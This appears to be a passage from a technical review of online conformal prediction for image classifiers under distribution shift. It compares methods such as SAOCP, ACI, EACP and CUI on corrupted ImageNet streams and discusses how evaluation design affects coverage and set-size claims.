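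Ordinary regret compares a method with one threshold for the whole stream, which is a poor standard if the images change halfway. Bhatnagar and colleagues instead minimise *strongly adaptive regret*, the largest regret over any interval of a given length. Their method, SAOCP, works as follows:

1. Start a new copy of a simple threshold-updating method at every image.
2. Give each copy a limited lifetime, set by the largest power of two that divides its starting position. The copy that starts at image 96 lives 32 times as long as the one that starts at image 97.
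3. Use a weighted average of the living copies' thresholds for the next prediction set.
4. Observe the label, update the copies, and give more weight to those with lower losses.

Short-lived copies learn only from recent images, so they can take over quickly after a change, while long-lived copies are steadier when nothing changes. The copies run SF-OGD, a version of the ACI update whose steps shrink as the stream goes on. Bhatnagar and colleagues also test SF-OGD alone.

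For thresholds between 0 and $D$, SAOCP's regret over any interval of $k$ images is provably at most $15D\sqrt{k(\log T+1)}$. In a stream of 3,000 images, this bound is about $450D$ for an interval of 100, but the total loss over 100 images can hardly exceed $90D$. The theorem therefore shows how regret grows with interval length, but evidence about windows of 100 images has to come from experiments. SAOCP's coverage guarantee on arbitrary data is also weaker than ACI's, because it applies to a randomised variant and depends on how smoothly the weights change.

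### The TinyImageNet and ImageNet streams

Bhatnagar and colleagues built streams from ImageNet, TinyImageNet (a smaller collection with 200 classes), and corrupted versions of both. They used a ResNet-50 as the base model and a variant of RAPS as the score. In the sudden streams, the images alternated between no corruption and the harshest of five severities, while in the gradual streams the severity rose one level at a time. Each level lasted for 500 randomly chosen images. The target coverage was 90%, and the results were averaged over windows of 100 images.

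SAOCP and SF-OGD kept window coverage closest to the target on both datasets, and their advantage was largest when the images changed suddenly. The other methods included FACI, which combines copies of ACI with different step sizes, and a method that gives recent images more weight. In the gradual streams, these other methods did worse mainly at the first change, from clean to slightly corrupted images, where the necessary set size also changed most.

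The methods differed less in set size. All of them returned sets of similar size except a version of SplitCP that recomputed its threshold from all past images. FACI and the reweighting method adjusted their set sizes more slowly after a change. On TinyImageNet, SAOCP had slightly better window coverage than SF-OGD with sets of about the same size. On ImageNet, the two methods had similar coverage, and SAOCP's sets tended to be smaller.

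Bhatnagar and colleagues compared these sizes with a reference computed from the true labels in each window. Their score always ranks labels by probability, so the reference is the smallest $k$ for which top-$k$ sets would contain the true label for 90% of the images in the window. A method that gives easy images smaller sets can average fewer labels than this, so the reference isn't a lower limit on average set size.

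Their experiments on forecasting numbers show why it matters when a method produces large sets. On 4,227 daily time series with one of the forecasting models, the recomputed SplitCP and SAOCP had the same median interval width, 0.349 on data scaled to run from 0 to 1, but coverage was 60% for SplitCP and 87% for SAOCP. SAOCP apparently widened its intervals when the forecasts were poor, though a few very wide intervals would barely change the median.

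### Large steps and small steps

With a large step, ACI adapts quickly to changes but reacts just as strongly to random variation. Gibbs and Candès chose a step of 0.005 because it kept the working rate fairly stable and still let it adapt to the shifts in their data, which included daily stock prices. With much smaller steps, ACI behaved like a fixed threshold. In their theory, the best step is larger when the ideal working rate moves faster, but nobody knows that speed in advance.

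The trade-off is easy to calculate in a simple model where the miss rate changes by the same amount as the working rate. The table assumes a 90% target and a starting rate of 0.10.

| Step size | Standard deviation of the working rate on stable data | Images needed to close half of a coverage gap | Largest possible coverage gap after 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.005 | 1,390 | 0.201 |
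| 0.005 | 0.015 | 140 | 0.021 |
| 0.05 | 0.047 | 14 | 0.003 |

The guarantee in the last column can't be used to choose a step size, because it keeps improving as the step size increases, even up to the useless value of 10.

Swings in the working rate make sets larger even if they leave average coverage unchanged. If the working rate were 1% half the time and 19% the other half, coverage would still average 90%. But a ResNet-50's ImageNet sets average 32 labels at a 1% rate, so the overall average would be more than 16 labels, compared with about 2 at a steady 10%.

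Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that with a constant step size the threshold never settles, even when the images are independent draws from one source and the base model stays fixed. It reaches both levels with 0% coverage and levels with 100% coverage infinitely often, because every run of good or bad luck eventually occurs. With a small step size, these extremes may be too rare to matter in practice, but smaller swings are always present.

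Their remedy is to shrink the steps. They also update the threshold itself:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta_t(\text{err}_t - \alpha), \qquad \eta_t = c\,t^{-1/2-\epsilon},$$

with $\epsilon$ between 0 and ½. On stable data with a unique ideal threshold, $q_t$ converges to it. If the scores also have a continuous distribution, the coverage of each new set approaches the target, which is much stronger than correct coverage on average. For arbitrary data, with scores between 0 and $B$ and steps that never increase, the average coverage error is at most

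$$\frac{B+\eta_1}{\eta_T\,T}.$$

With $B = 1$, $c = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.050 after 10,000 images, compared with 0.020 for a constant step of 0.005. Decaying steps give a weaker guarantee for arbitrary data but more stability.

They also react slowly to a late shift. Suppose the score is $1-\hat p$ and a shift cuts every true-label probability to a quarter of its value, so the THR threshold has to fall from 0.11 to 0.0275. In the opening example, this shift raised the miss rate to 30%. If the shift comes after 10,000 images, the step is 0.004 and recovery takes at least 100 more images. If it comes after a million, the step is 0.00025 and recovery takes more than 1,600. An evaluation whose only shift comes near the start of the stream would not reveal this weakness.

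Angelopoulos and colleagues allow users to reset the step to a larger value when they suspect a shift. Average coverage still converges if resets are rare enough and the steps don't shrink too fast between them. Users need a way to detect the shift. An evaluator should count false alarms as well as late alarms, since each reset brings back the swings.

### How small the sets can be

Coverage is easy to guarantee on an arbitrary stream, but set size is not. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) studies a method that each day predicts an interval for a number between 0 and 1 before seeing that number. The paper compares the method with the shortest fixed interval that would have reached the target coverage over the whole sequence.

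If the sequence is exchangeable, a method can nearly match that standard. With high probability, its intervals are at most as long as the best fixed interval or a chosen minimum width, whichever is larger, and its expected coverage falls short by an amount that shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{\log T/T}$.

For arbitrary sequences, the method has to accept longer intervals, more misses or both. If its intervals may be at most $\mu$ times as long as the best fixed one, the number of misses can grow to about

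$$\frac{\log(1/w)}{\log \mu} \times \alpha T ,$$

where $w$ is the minimum width. With $w = 0.001$ and $\mu = 10$, the factor is 3, so a target of 10% misses becomes about 30%, leaving aside constants. Srinivas proves that no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor when the limit applies to the longest interval.

Her main example carries over to labels. Suppose the target coverage is 50% and every image in the first half of a stream needs a set of 30 labels. In the second half, every image needs either all 1,000 labels or just one, and nobody can know which in advance.

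| Strategy | Second half needs 1,000 labels | Second half needs one label |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed size in hindsight | 30 | 1 |
| Cover the first half only | 15 | 15 |
| Cover the second half only | 500 | 0.5 |
| Cover half of each | 258 | 7.8 |

Covering the first half of the stream works well in one future but gives sets 15 times too large in the other. Covering half the images in each half gives sets about eight times too large in both. Neither choice works well in both futures because the method must decide how many labels to include in the early sets before it is clear whether later images will be easier.

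The example also shows that keeping sets small on average can conflict with maintaining coverage in every window. If only average coverage is measured, a method can produce smaller sets by letting coverage drop on the hardest stretch. To reach 90% coverage in every window, it has to return large sets there. When two methods have the same average coverage, the one with smaller sets may have failed to cover the hardest images.

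Srinivas also proves that a method with a useful size guarantee for every sequence must make substantially more mistakes than the target on some stable sequence. This "no best of both worlds" result is compatible with the claim by Angelopoulos and colleagues that decaying steps give the best of both worlds, because they guarantee only coverage on arbitrary data, while Srinivas also requires short intervals there. Her theorems concern intervals of numbers, so the exact factors don't transfer to sets of image labels.

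Two papers avoid the conflict by judging set size only against stable data. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) argues that the best overall size isn't well defined on fully arbitrary data, and analyses size for independent scores from one distribution. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) controls coverage on arbitrary inputs but compares cost with the best result on random inputs.

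Liu shows that a strict enough coverage rule makes sets larger even on stable data. The rule is that the number of misses after $t$ images must never exceed $\alpha t$. At a 90% target, the first nine sets must therefore contain every label. With 1,000 labels, those nine sets add 0.9 labels to the average set size over 10,000 images. Under certain conditions on how size varies with coverage, the smallest possible total excess in set size over $T$ images grows like $\log T$ if size is judged only at a known end point, like $T^{1/3}$ if expected size must be kept low at every point, and like $\sqrt{T}$ if size is judged at the worst point in hindsight. In all three cases, the excess per image shrinks towards zero.

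In Liu's test on house prices, ordinary ACI broke the rule in every run, by up to 12 misses. A guard prevented every violation by returning the full set whenever another miss would break the rule. It made the intervals 3% to 4% longer on average.

### Delayed and missing labels

The methods so far assume that each label arrives before the next image. If it arrives $\tau$ images later, ACI can use the result for image $t$ only to set the working rate for image $t+\tau$. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, note that this is equivalent to running $\tau$ separate copies of ACI in rotation. With a delay of ten, a stream of 10,000 images gives each copy only 1,000, and applying the ordinary bound to each copy loosens the guarantee from 0.018 to 0.18. In *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026), a maximum delay of $D$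 rounds likewise multiplies the step-size terms in the guarantees by $D$.

Whether a delay matters depends on how long conditions last. A label that arrives 100 images late is still useful if fog lasts for 5,000 images, but not if the weather changes every 50. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. In simulations, this ratio explained performance well for one common kind of time dependence and less well for two others.

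When some labels never arrive, the usual correction is to take larger steps for those that do. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the online update to labels that appear only with some probability, and *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes a version that divides each step by that probability. If one image in ten gets a label, a labelled miss lowers the working rate by 0.045 instead of 0.0045. The average movement stays the same, but in the simple model above the standard deviation on stable data grows from 0.015 to about 0.047. The threshold then varies as much as it would with a step size of 0.05 but adapts no faster than with 0.005.

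This correction requires the right probability that each image gets a label. If people skip blurred photographs because they are hard to label, and the program assumes that every image is equally likely to get a label, the working rate settles at a level that suits the sharp ones. The problem is worse when no image can have both a label and a prediction set. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the program receives a label only when it does not return a set, so it cannot check whether a returned set was correct.

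*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies another pattern of missing labels, in which users pick a label from the set and the true label is revealed only if the set contains it. The ACI update still works because it uses only whether the set contained the true label. SAOCP also needs the true label's score to compute its losses, and that score is missing whenever the set excludes the true label. Adding only the known scores to the calibration set would make the threshold too strict, because the missing scores are the ones that fit worst. A test stream should therefore withhold labels in the same pattern as the deployment, and the evaluator should keep the withheld labels to measure coverage on every image.

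## Reading results from fixed shifts and changing streams

EACP, the label-free method that also updates the base model, kept coverage near or above its 90% target when the severity of corruption was fixed. When Kasa and colleagues ran it on a stream of mixed corruptions, coverage averaged 88% and fell to about 70% in the worst stretch of 128 images. The two results measure coverage under different conditions, so a reader needs to know how the stream was made before comparing them.

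### Building a stream from ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C has every corruption at five severities, so an evaluator can make a stream by choosing an order. Bhatnagar and colleagues began with clean images and changed the severity every 500 images. Kasa and colleagues modified this design and included no clean images in either of their two streams. The gradual stream rises from severity 1 to 5 and then falls back to 1, while the sudden stream alternates between 1 and 5.

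In the main streams, the type of corruption also varies at random. Kasa and colleagues ran easier streams too, in which the severity changes but the type stays the same, such as brightness throughout. These show how well a method handles one type of corruption as it becomes more severe. Mixed streams also test whether an update that suits noise hurts performance when the corruption changes to blur.

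Kasa and colleagues don't state how many images they used at each severity. If they kept the earlier design's 500 images per severity, one rise and fall in severity takes 5,000 images.

### The worst window of 128 images

Average coverage can hide a bad stretch, so both papers also report the worst window. With $\text{err}_i = 1$ for a miss and 0 for a hit, the worst-window coverage error and the worst-window size over 128 consecutive images are

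$$\text{LCE}_{128} = \max_t \left|\,\alpha - \frac{1}{128}\sum_{i=t}^{t+127} \text{err}_i\right|, \qquad \text{LSS}_{128} = \max_t \frac{1}{128}\sum_{i=t}^{t+127} |C(x_i)| .$$

The first formula follows Bhatnagar and colleagues, who used windows of 20 and 100. It takes the absolute value, so too few misses in a window also count as error. At a 90% target, coverage can exceed the target by at most 0.10, so any larger error must come from too many misses. An error of 0.20 then means coverage of 0.70, or about 38 misses where 13 would be normal.

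Even a sound method has some windows whose coverage is far from the target by chance. If each image has an independent 10% chance of a miss, the coverage of one window has a standard deviation of 0.027, so most windows have coverage between 0.85 and 0.95. But the measure takes the largest error among thousands of overlapping windows, so it tends to grow with the length of the stream. By an approximate calculation, the typical worst-window error of such a method is 0.06 in a stream of 1,000 images, 0.08 in one of 5,000 and 0.10 in one of 50,000. Worst-window errors from streams of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable. An evaluator can simulate independent misses for a stream of the same length and report the simulated worst-window error next to the measured one.

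Methods that receive labels can have a worst-window error below this chance level. They loosen the threshold after a miss, which spreads misses more evenly than if they were independent. The all-or-nothing rule, which leaves every tenth set empty and puts every class in the others, has a worst-window error below 0.01. An error far below the chance level is a sign of strong feedback, and the sets may be very large.

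Picking the worst window also makes coverage look lower than it really was. In a stretch of 1,000 images with a true coverage of 0.78, the worst window's measured coverage would be 0.70 or lower about half the time.

### EACP against methods that see labels

The table gives all of Kasa and colleagues' stream results at a 90% target. Each cell lists the gradual stream first, then the sudden stream. ECP and EACP use squared scaling. FACI is a variant of adaptive conformal inference (ACI), and ETA is the model update inside EACP. The three methods whose names start with "Mag" come from *Discounted Adaptive Online Learning* (2024), which proposes threshold updates that can gradually reduce the weight of old errors. With a discount of 0.99 per image, an error 700 images back has less than a thousandth of the weight of a new one.

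| Method | Sees test labels | Coverage | Labels per set | Worst-window error | Worst-window size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitCP | No | 0.59 / 0.59 | 3.1 / 2.8 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| SAOCP | Yes | 0.79 / 0.78 | 145 / 139 | 0.24 / 0.28 | 353 / 349 |
| FACI | Yes | 0.90 / 0.90 | 101 / 142 | 0.07 / 0.09 | 455 / 450 |
| MagL-D | Yes | 0.90 / 0.90 | 403 / 355 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 856 / 844 |
| MagL | Yes | 0.90 / 0.90 | 117 / 168 | 0.06 / 0.3 | 573 / 704 |
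| MagDis | Yes | 0.90 / 0.90 | 417 / 372 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 841 / 852 |
| ETA alone | No | 0.69 / 0.67 | 2.9 / 2.7 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 3.4 / 3.5 |
| ECP | No | 0.84 / 0.82 | 36.6 / 37.5 | 0.35 / 0.38 | 90.4 / 88.5 |
| EACP | No | 0.88 / 0.86 | 22.4 / 23.1 | 0.20 / 0.28 | 47.8 / 55.7 |

EACP clearly beats ECP, with higher coverage and smaller sets on both streams. On the gradual stream, its average coverage is two points lower than FACI's, and it returns less than a quarter as many labels. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Kasa and colleagues write that their methods "nearly match the performance of fully supervised methods". That is fair for average coverage on the gradual stream, but it isn't true of the worst window, where EACP covered about 0.70 and FACI at least 0.83. On the sudden stream, EACP's coverage in the worst window was 0.62. If coverage were steady at 90%, chance could not plausibly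 produce a window as low as 0.70 or 0.62.

Part of EACP's reduction in set size may come from returning small sets in these bad stretches. To show how much, Kasa and colleagues would have to report coverage and set size at each severity level in the stream.

Two entries for the label-using methods need checking. One is MagL's worst-window error on the sudden stream, which is printed as 0.3, although the neighbouring entries have two decimals. The value may be 0.30, far worse than on the gradual stream, or a misprint for 0.03.

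SAOCP's coverage of 0.79 is more puzzling, because its window coverage stayed close to 0.90 in the ImageNet streams of Bhatnagar and colleagues, who proposed the method. (Kasa and colleagues credit SAOCP to a different paper.) Bhatnagar and colleagues used different streams and a different conformal score, a variant of RAPS. Without a rerun, the 0.79 is not good evidence of SAOCP's normal performance.

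The score may also explain why the label-using methods returned such large sets. Suppose they adjusted a threshold on $1-\hat p$, the THR score used in the rest of the paper. A threshold of 0.995 would admit every label with a probability of at least 0.005, which is at most 200 labels. Raising the threshold by another 0.005, to 1, would admit all 1,000. Badly corrupted images need thresholds in this range, so the method would jump between too few labels and all of them. With $-\log \hat p$ as the score, the same step would lower the probability threshold by only about 0.5% of its value. An evaluator should run the online methods with both scores before concluding that label feedback requires hundreds of labels per set.

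Such jumping could explain MagL-D's average set size of 403 in the table. If it returned all 1,000 labels for 37% of images and 50 labels for the rest, its average would be about 400. The share of full sets would show whether this happened, but Kasa and colleagues don't report it.

### The same methods on fixed shifts

The gradual stream includes all five severities equally often, so averaging the fixed-shift results over severities gives a rough forecast of its results. The next table covers contrast, brightness, Gaussian noise and motion blur, the four corruptions that Kasa and colleagues list individually.

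| Method | Average coverage, fixed shifts | Coverage, gradual stream |
|---|---|---|
| SplitCP | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| ECP | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ETA alone | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| EACP | 0.92 | 0.88 |

SplitCP never changes, so the order of the images can't affect its average. That average is about the same on the stream as on the random mixture, which suggests that these four corruptions are about as hard as the mixture. ECP, which also leaves the base model unchanged, has matching averages too. The two methods that update the model lose coverage on the stream, and ETA alone loses eleven points.

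The loss therefore seems to come from updating the network, not from scaling the scores. Every batch pushes the model in a similar direction when the shift is fixed, but updates can work against each other in a mixed stream. The comparison uses only four of 19 corruptions, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but a reader shouldn't expect EACP's fixed-shift coverage of 0.92 to carry over to a stream.

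### Giving each method the other's advantage

EACP uses a network that adapts to the corrupted images without any labels, while FACI uses the original network but receives the true label after every image. Because the methods differ in both ways, we can't tell from the table which advantage matters more.

A cleaner experiment, which Kasa and colleagues don't report, would run FACI on the probabilities from the network that ETA updates. The online framework allows this, since Bhatnagar and colleagues explicitly let the base model change over time and ACI's bound on average error depends only on the sequence of hits and misses. If FACI needed only 25 labels per set on the updated network, the update would explain EACP's small sets, but if it still needed 100, the online threshold would explain why FACI's sets are larger.

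The reverse experiment is to give labels to methods that adapt the network. In *CPATTA*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied a system that uses a score derived from conformal prediction to select a few test images in each batch, has people label them, and trains on the labels. For a fair comparison, they gave the label-free methods labels for randomly chosen images, within the same budget. They also let rival label-using methods train on the calibration images, which their own method used only for calibration.

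On corrupted TinyImageNet at the harshest severity, Shi and colleagues' method classified 34.8% of images correctly as they arrived. SimATTA, the best competing method that also chose which images to label, reached 33.3%, and Tent with random labels reached 12.7%. Even with the same number of labels, accuracy therefore depended on which images were labelled and how the model was trained. The experiment doesn't settle the question about prediction sets, because the paper reports accuracy and coverage gaps but no set sizes. Its main results on this dataset also use error rates of 30% to 50%.

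They adjust the sets using *pseudo coverage*, the share of images whose set contains the model's own top label. With the THR score, every non-empty set contains the top label of the model that made it, so pseudo coverage for the adapting model's sets is the share that aren't empty. It stays high even when the model is confident but wrong. This may be one reason ordinary SplitCP sometimes had smaller coverage gaps on TinyImageNet while the stream was running.

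Label requests also complicate reporting. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* counts an image as uncovered if the program asks for its label, but averages set size over only the other images. Suppose a program asks for labels on 100 of 1,000 images and returns three-label sets for the other 900, of which 855 contain the correct label. Its coverage under this rule is 85.5%, although 95% of the sets it returned contain the correct label. The rule is reasonable if stated, but the coverage is calculated over all 1,000 images and the average set size over only 900.

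FACI is also designed to push its average coverage to 90%, however large its sets become, while nothing forces EACP to reach that target. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much such a requirement increases set size and compares ACI with a version of SplitCP under the same long-run guarantee. EACP and FACI need a similar comparison. The simplest way is to loosen EACP's threshold until it also covers 90% of the stream and then compare the set sizes.

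### What else differs between the settings

With a fixed shift, ECP can compute its entropy quantile from the whole test set before it returns the first prediction set. On a stream, it can use only the images seen so far or the current batch. In a batch of 64, the estimated 90% quantile could easily lie anywhere between the true 82nd and 97th percentiles, so the threshold varies from batch to batch even if conditions don't change.

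The mix of images in a batch matters even more to a network with batch normalisation. Such a network can correct for fog using averages over 64 foggy images, but averages over a mixture of fog, noise and blur don't suit any of the three well. Kasa and colleagues don't make clear whether they drew a new corruption for each image or kept one for a run of images, so their result could reflect either case.

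Class order has a similar effect. Benchmark streams usually shuffle the classes, but a camera at a bus stop may record 200 buses in a row. The batch averages reflect buses as well as the weather, and a model that lowers its entropy on them may start to label other images as buses. ETA may instead skip most of the bus images because they are too similar to earlier ones, and so hardly adapt. An evaluator can test this by running the same images twice, once shuffled and once sorted into runs of a single class. A fixed threshold on a fixed model gives the same average coverage and set size in both runs, so any change must come from the adaptation.

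Results also depend on whether the model predicts before or after it learns from a batch. Kasa and colleagues describe updating the model on a batch and then forming the prediction sets. Shi and colleagues require predictions as soon as the images arrive, and they also report accuracy after the stream ends. On corrupted TinyImageNet, the same method had an accuracy of 34.8% on arrival and 44.6% after the stream. The second figure comes from a model that has already had the chance to learn from all the corruptions, so it is closer to a fixed-shift result than to live use.

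*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that an unexpected shift can make the next set miss the true answer with probability close to one, because the method must return that set before the true answer is available. Some loss of coverage right after a sudden change is therefore unavoidable, so it is useful to measure how long the loss lasts. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) defines *recovery time* as the number of steps until the probability of coverage returns to its target.

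A sliding-window average overstates recovery time. Suppose coverage drops to 50% for 20 images after a change and then returns to 90%. The average over the latest 128 images falls to about 84% and doesn't return to 90% until image 148, when the last of those 20 images leaves the window. Repeating the stream with different images and computing coverage across repeats at each position after the change gives a better measure. With 400 repeats, the standard error at each position is 1.5 percentage points when coverage is 90%.

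### When adaptation goes on for millions of images

A stream of 5,000 images contains only 78 batches of 64. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens to accuracy when a model keeps adapting for much longer. The usual long benchmark joins 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, for a total of 750,000 images. *RDumb* introduced streams ten times as long, called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC).

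Each CCC image has two corruptions. As the stream goes on, one becomes weaker and the other stronger in steps of a quarter of a severity level, until a new corruption replaces the weaker one. Each step lasts 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images. Press and colleagues measured how well an unadapted ResNet-50 classified each combination, then chose a path along which its accuracy stayed nearly constant. A fall in a method's accuracy therefore can't come from the images getting harder for the original model.

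The table shows average accuracy in percent. RDumb is ETA with a reset to the original weights after every 1,000 updates.

| Method | 750,000-image stream | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New batch averages only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

On the shorter stream, ETA looked stable and more than doubled the original model's accuracy. On CCC-Medium, its accuracy ended up far below the original model's, which Press and colleagues call *collapse*. They found that ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then slowly declined, so a short test can miss the decline.

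Kasa and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that ETA works on continuously changing data. The results support this claim for the shorter stream and CCC-Easy, but ETA collapses on the other two streams. If Kasa and colleagues' own stream had 5,000 images, it ended before ETA would normally have reached its peak, so it doesn't show how ETA performs in long-term use.

Press and colleagues didn't measure prediction sets, but with a collapsed, confident model, EACP would return small sets that rarely contain the right label. An online method that uses labels to adjust its threshold after each miss would restore average coverage, but only by returning nearly every label. Neither result would be useful, and set size would reveal the problem only in the second case.

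The growth of the network's weights isn't a good early warning either. Press and colleagues found that the weights grew without limit during entropy minimisation, but only after accuracy had collapsed. Comparing the updated model with the frozen original on occasional labelled images is a more direct check.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that no single reset interval suits every case. It also finds long-run decline on the drawings in ImageNet-R, on DomainNet, and with newer methods in which a slowly changing copy of the model guides the updates, so the problem is not confined to artificial corruptions or to ETA.

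Press and colleagues partly answer this concern. On the corruptions they reserved for tuning, accuracy was between 46.0% and 46.7% for any reset interval from 500 to 2,000 updates, so the exact choice mattered little there. They also argue that the model recovers quickly after a reset. Both sides can be right because they look at different measures. With an interval of 1,000 updates, the model resets every 64,000 images, and accuracy takes about 12,500 images to peak again. This recovery barely affects the average, but it leaves room for nearly 100 separate windows of 128 images with reduced coverage. Anyone who runs EACP with resets should report coverage by the number of images since the last reset.

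### Prediction sets for a model that keeps adapting

Most of the work on continual adaptation reports accuracy alone. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Uncertainty Indicator for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, added prediction sets to six adaptation methods, including RDumb. Their method, CUI, works as follows:

1. Keep a small labelled calibration set from the original data, with 500 images for ImageNet.
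2. Recompute the calibration scores with the current model, so that the threshold keeps up with the updates.
3. Run both the calibration images and the new batch through the original and the current model, and measure how far the outputs differ between the two groups of images.
4. Loosen the threshold in proportion to that difference.

Step 2 removes EACP's mismatch between the updated model and the old threshold. Step 4 needs a factor that sets how much to loosen the threshold. Lyu and colleagues show that a small factor corrects too little and a large one too much, so the caution about settings chosen on a benchmark applies here too. Anyone who reimplements the method should also check the sign of the correction, because the printed formula lowers an upper limit on $1-\hat p$, which would make the sets smaller.

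On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with a 90% target, all six adaptation methods had coverage between 86% and 89%. The sets averaged between 77 and 273 labels, depending on the method and the calibration images. With RDumb and separate calibration images, they averaged 157 labels at 88.6% coverage. EACP's largest window average was 56 labels. The two experiments use different streams, but the difference in set size supports the suspicion that EACP's sets were too small during the most severe stretches.

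Lyu and colleagues also compared CUI with SplitCP and QTC on an adapting model, but they don't name the dataset. At a 90% target with separate calibration images, SplitCP covered 37% with 0.52 labels per set, QTC covered 56% with 1.10, and CUI covered 86% with 9.30. QTC did about as well as CUI early in the stream but fell behind later, which they attribute to accumulated errors in the model. A test that restarts the model before each corruption would not have shown this decline.

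The model's error rate was 35%, so returning only its top label for every image would have covered 65% of them, more than QTC did and with smaller sets. SplitCP's sets must have been empty for at least 48% of the images, and adding the top label to those sets would have raised its coverage from 37% to at least 65%. CUI still has by far the highest coverage, but much of its lead over QTC and SplitCP comes from their empty or misplaced sets rather than from a better estimate of the shift.

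### Which claims each setting supports

Testing under a fixed shift supports claims about a specific condition, such as coverage under heavy fog. It also makes it easier to compare scores at equal coverage, because the conditions don't change partway through. It can't show how fast a method reacts to a change, whether earlier updates hurt later performance, or how the method performs after a million images.

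A changing stream can show these things, but its average coverage is less informative. For a method that sees labels, the update rule largely determines that average. For a label-free method, the average depends on how long the stream spends at each severity, so a stream with a larger share of mildly shifted images would raise it without any change to the method.

EACP's results therefore support the claim that it improves on ECP and SplitCP on the corruptions and streams tested, but not that it keeps coverage near 90% throughout a stream. They also don't show whether it beats an online method that uses the same updated network.

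| Claim | Test that can support it |
|---|---|
| The sets reach 90% coverage in fog of a given severity | A fixed shift, reported separately for that corruption and severity |
| One score needs fewer labels than another | A fixed shift, with both scores at equal coverage |
| Coverage recovers within 200 images of a sudden change | Many repeats of a sudden stream, with coverage at each position after the change |
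| No short stretch falls far below the target | A stream of stated length, with the worst window next to the chance level for that length |
| Label feedback is worth its cost | The same stream and the same updated network, with and without labels |
| The model can keep adapting for months | Millions of images, next to a frozen copy of the original model |
| The method works on a fixed street camera | Recorded images in their original order, with labels delayed or missing as they would be in use |
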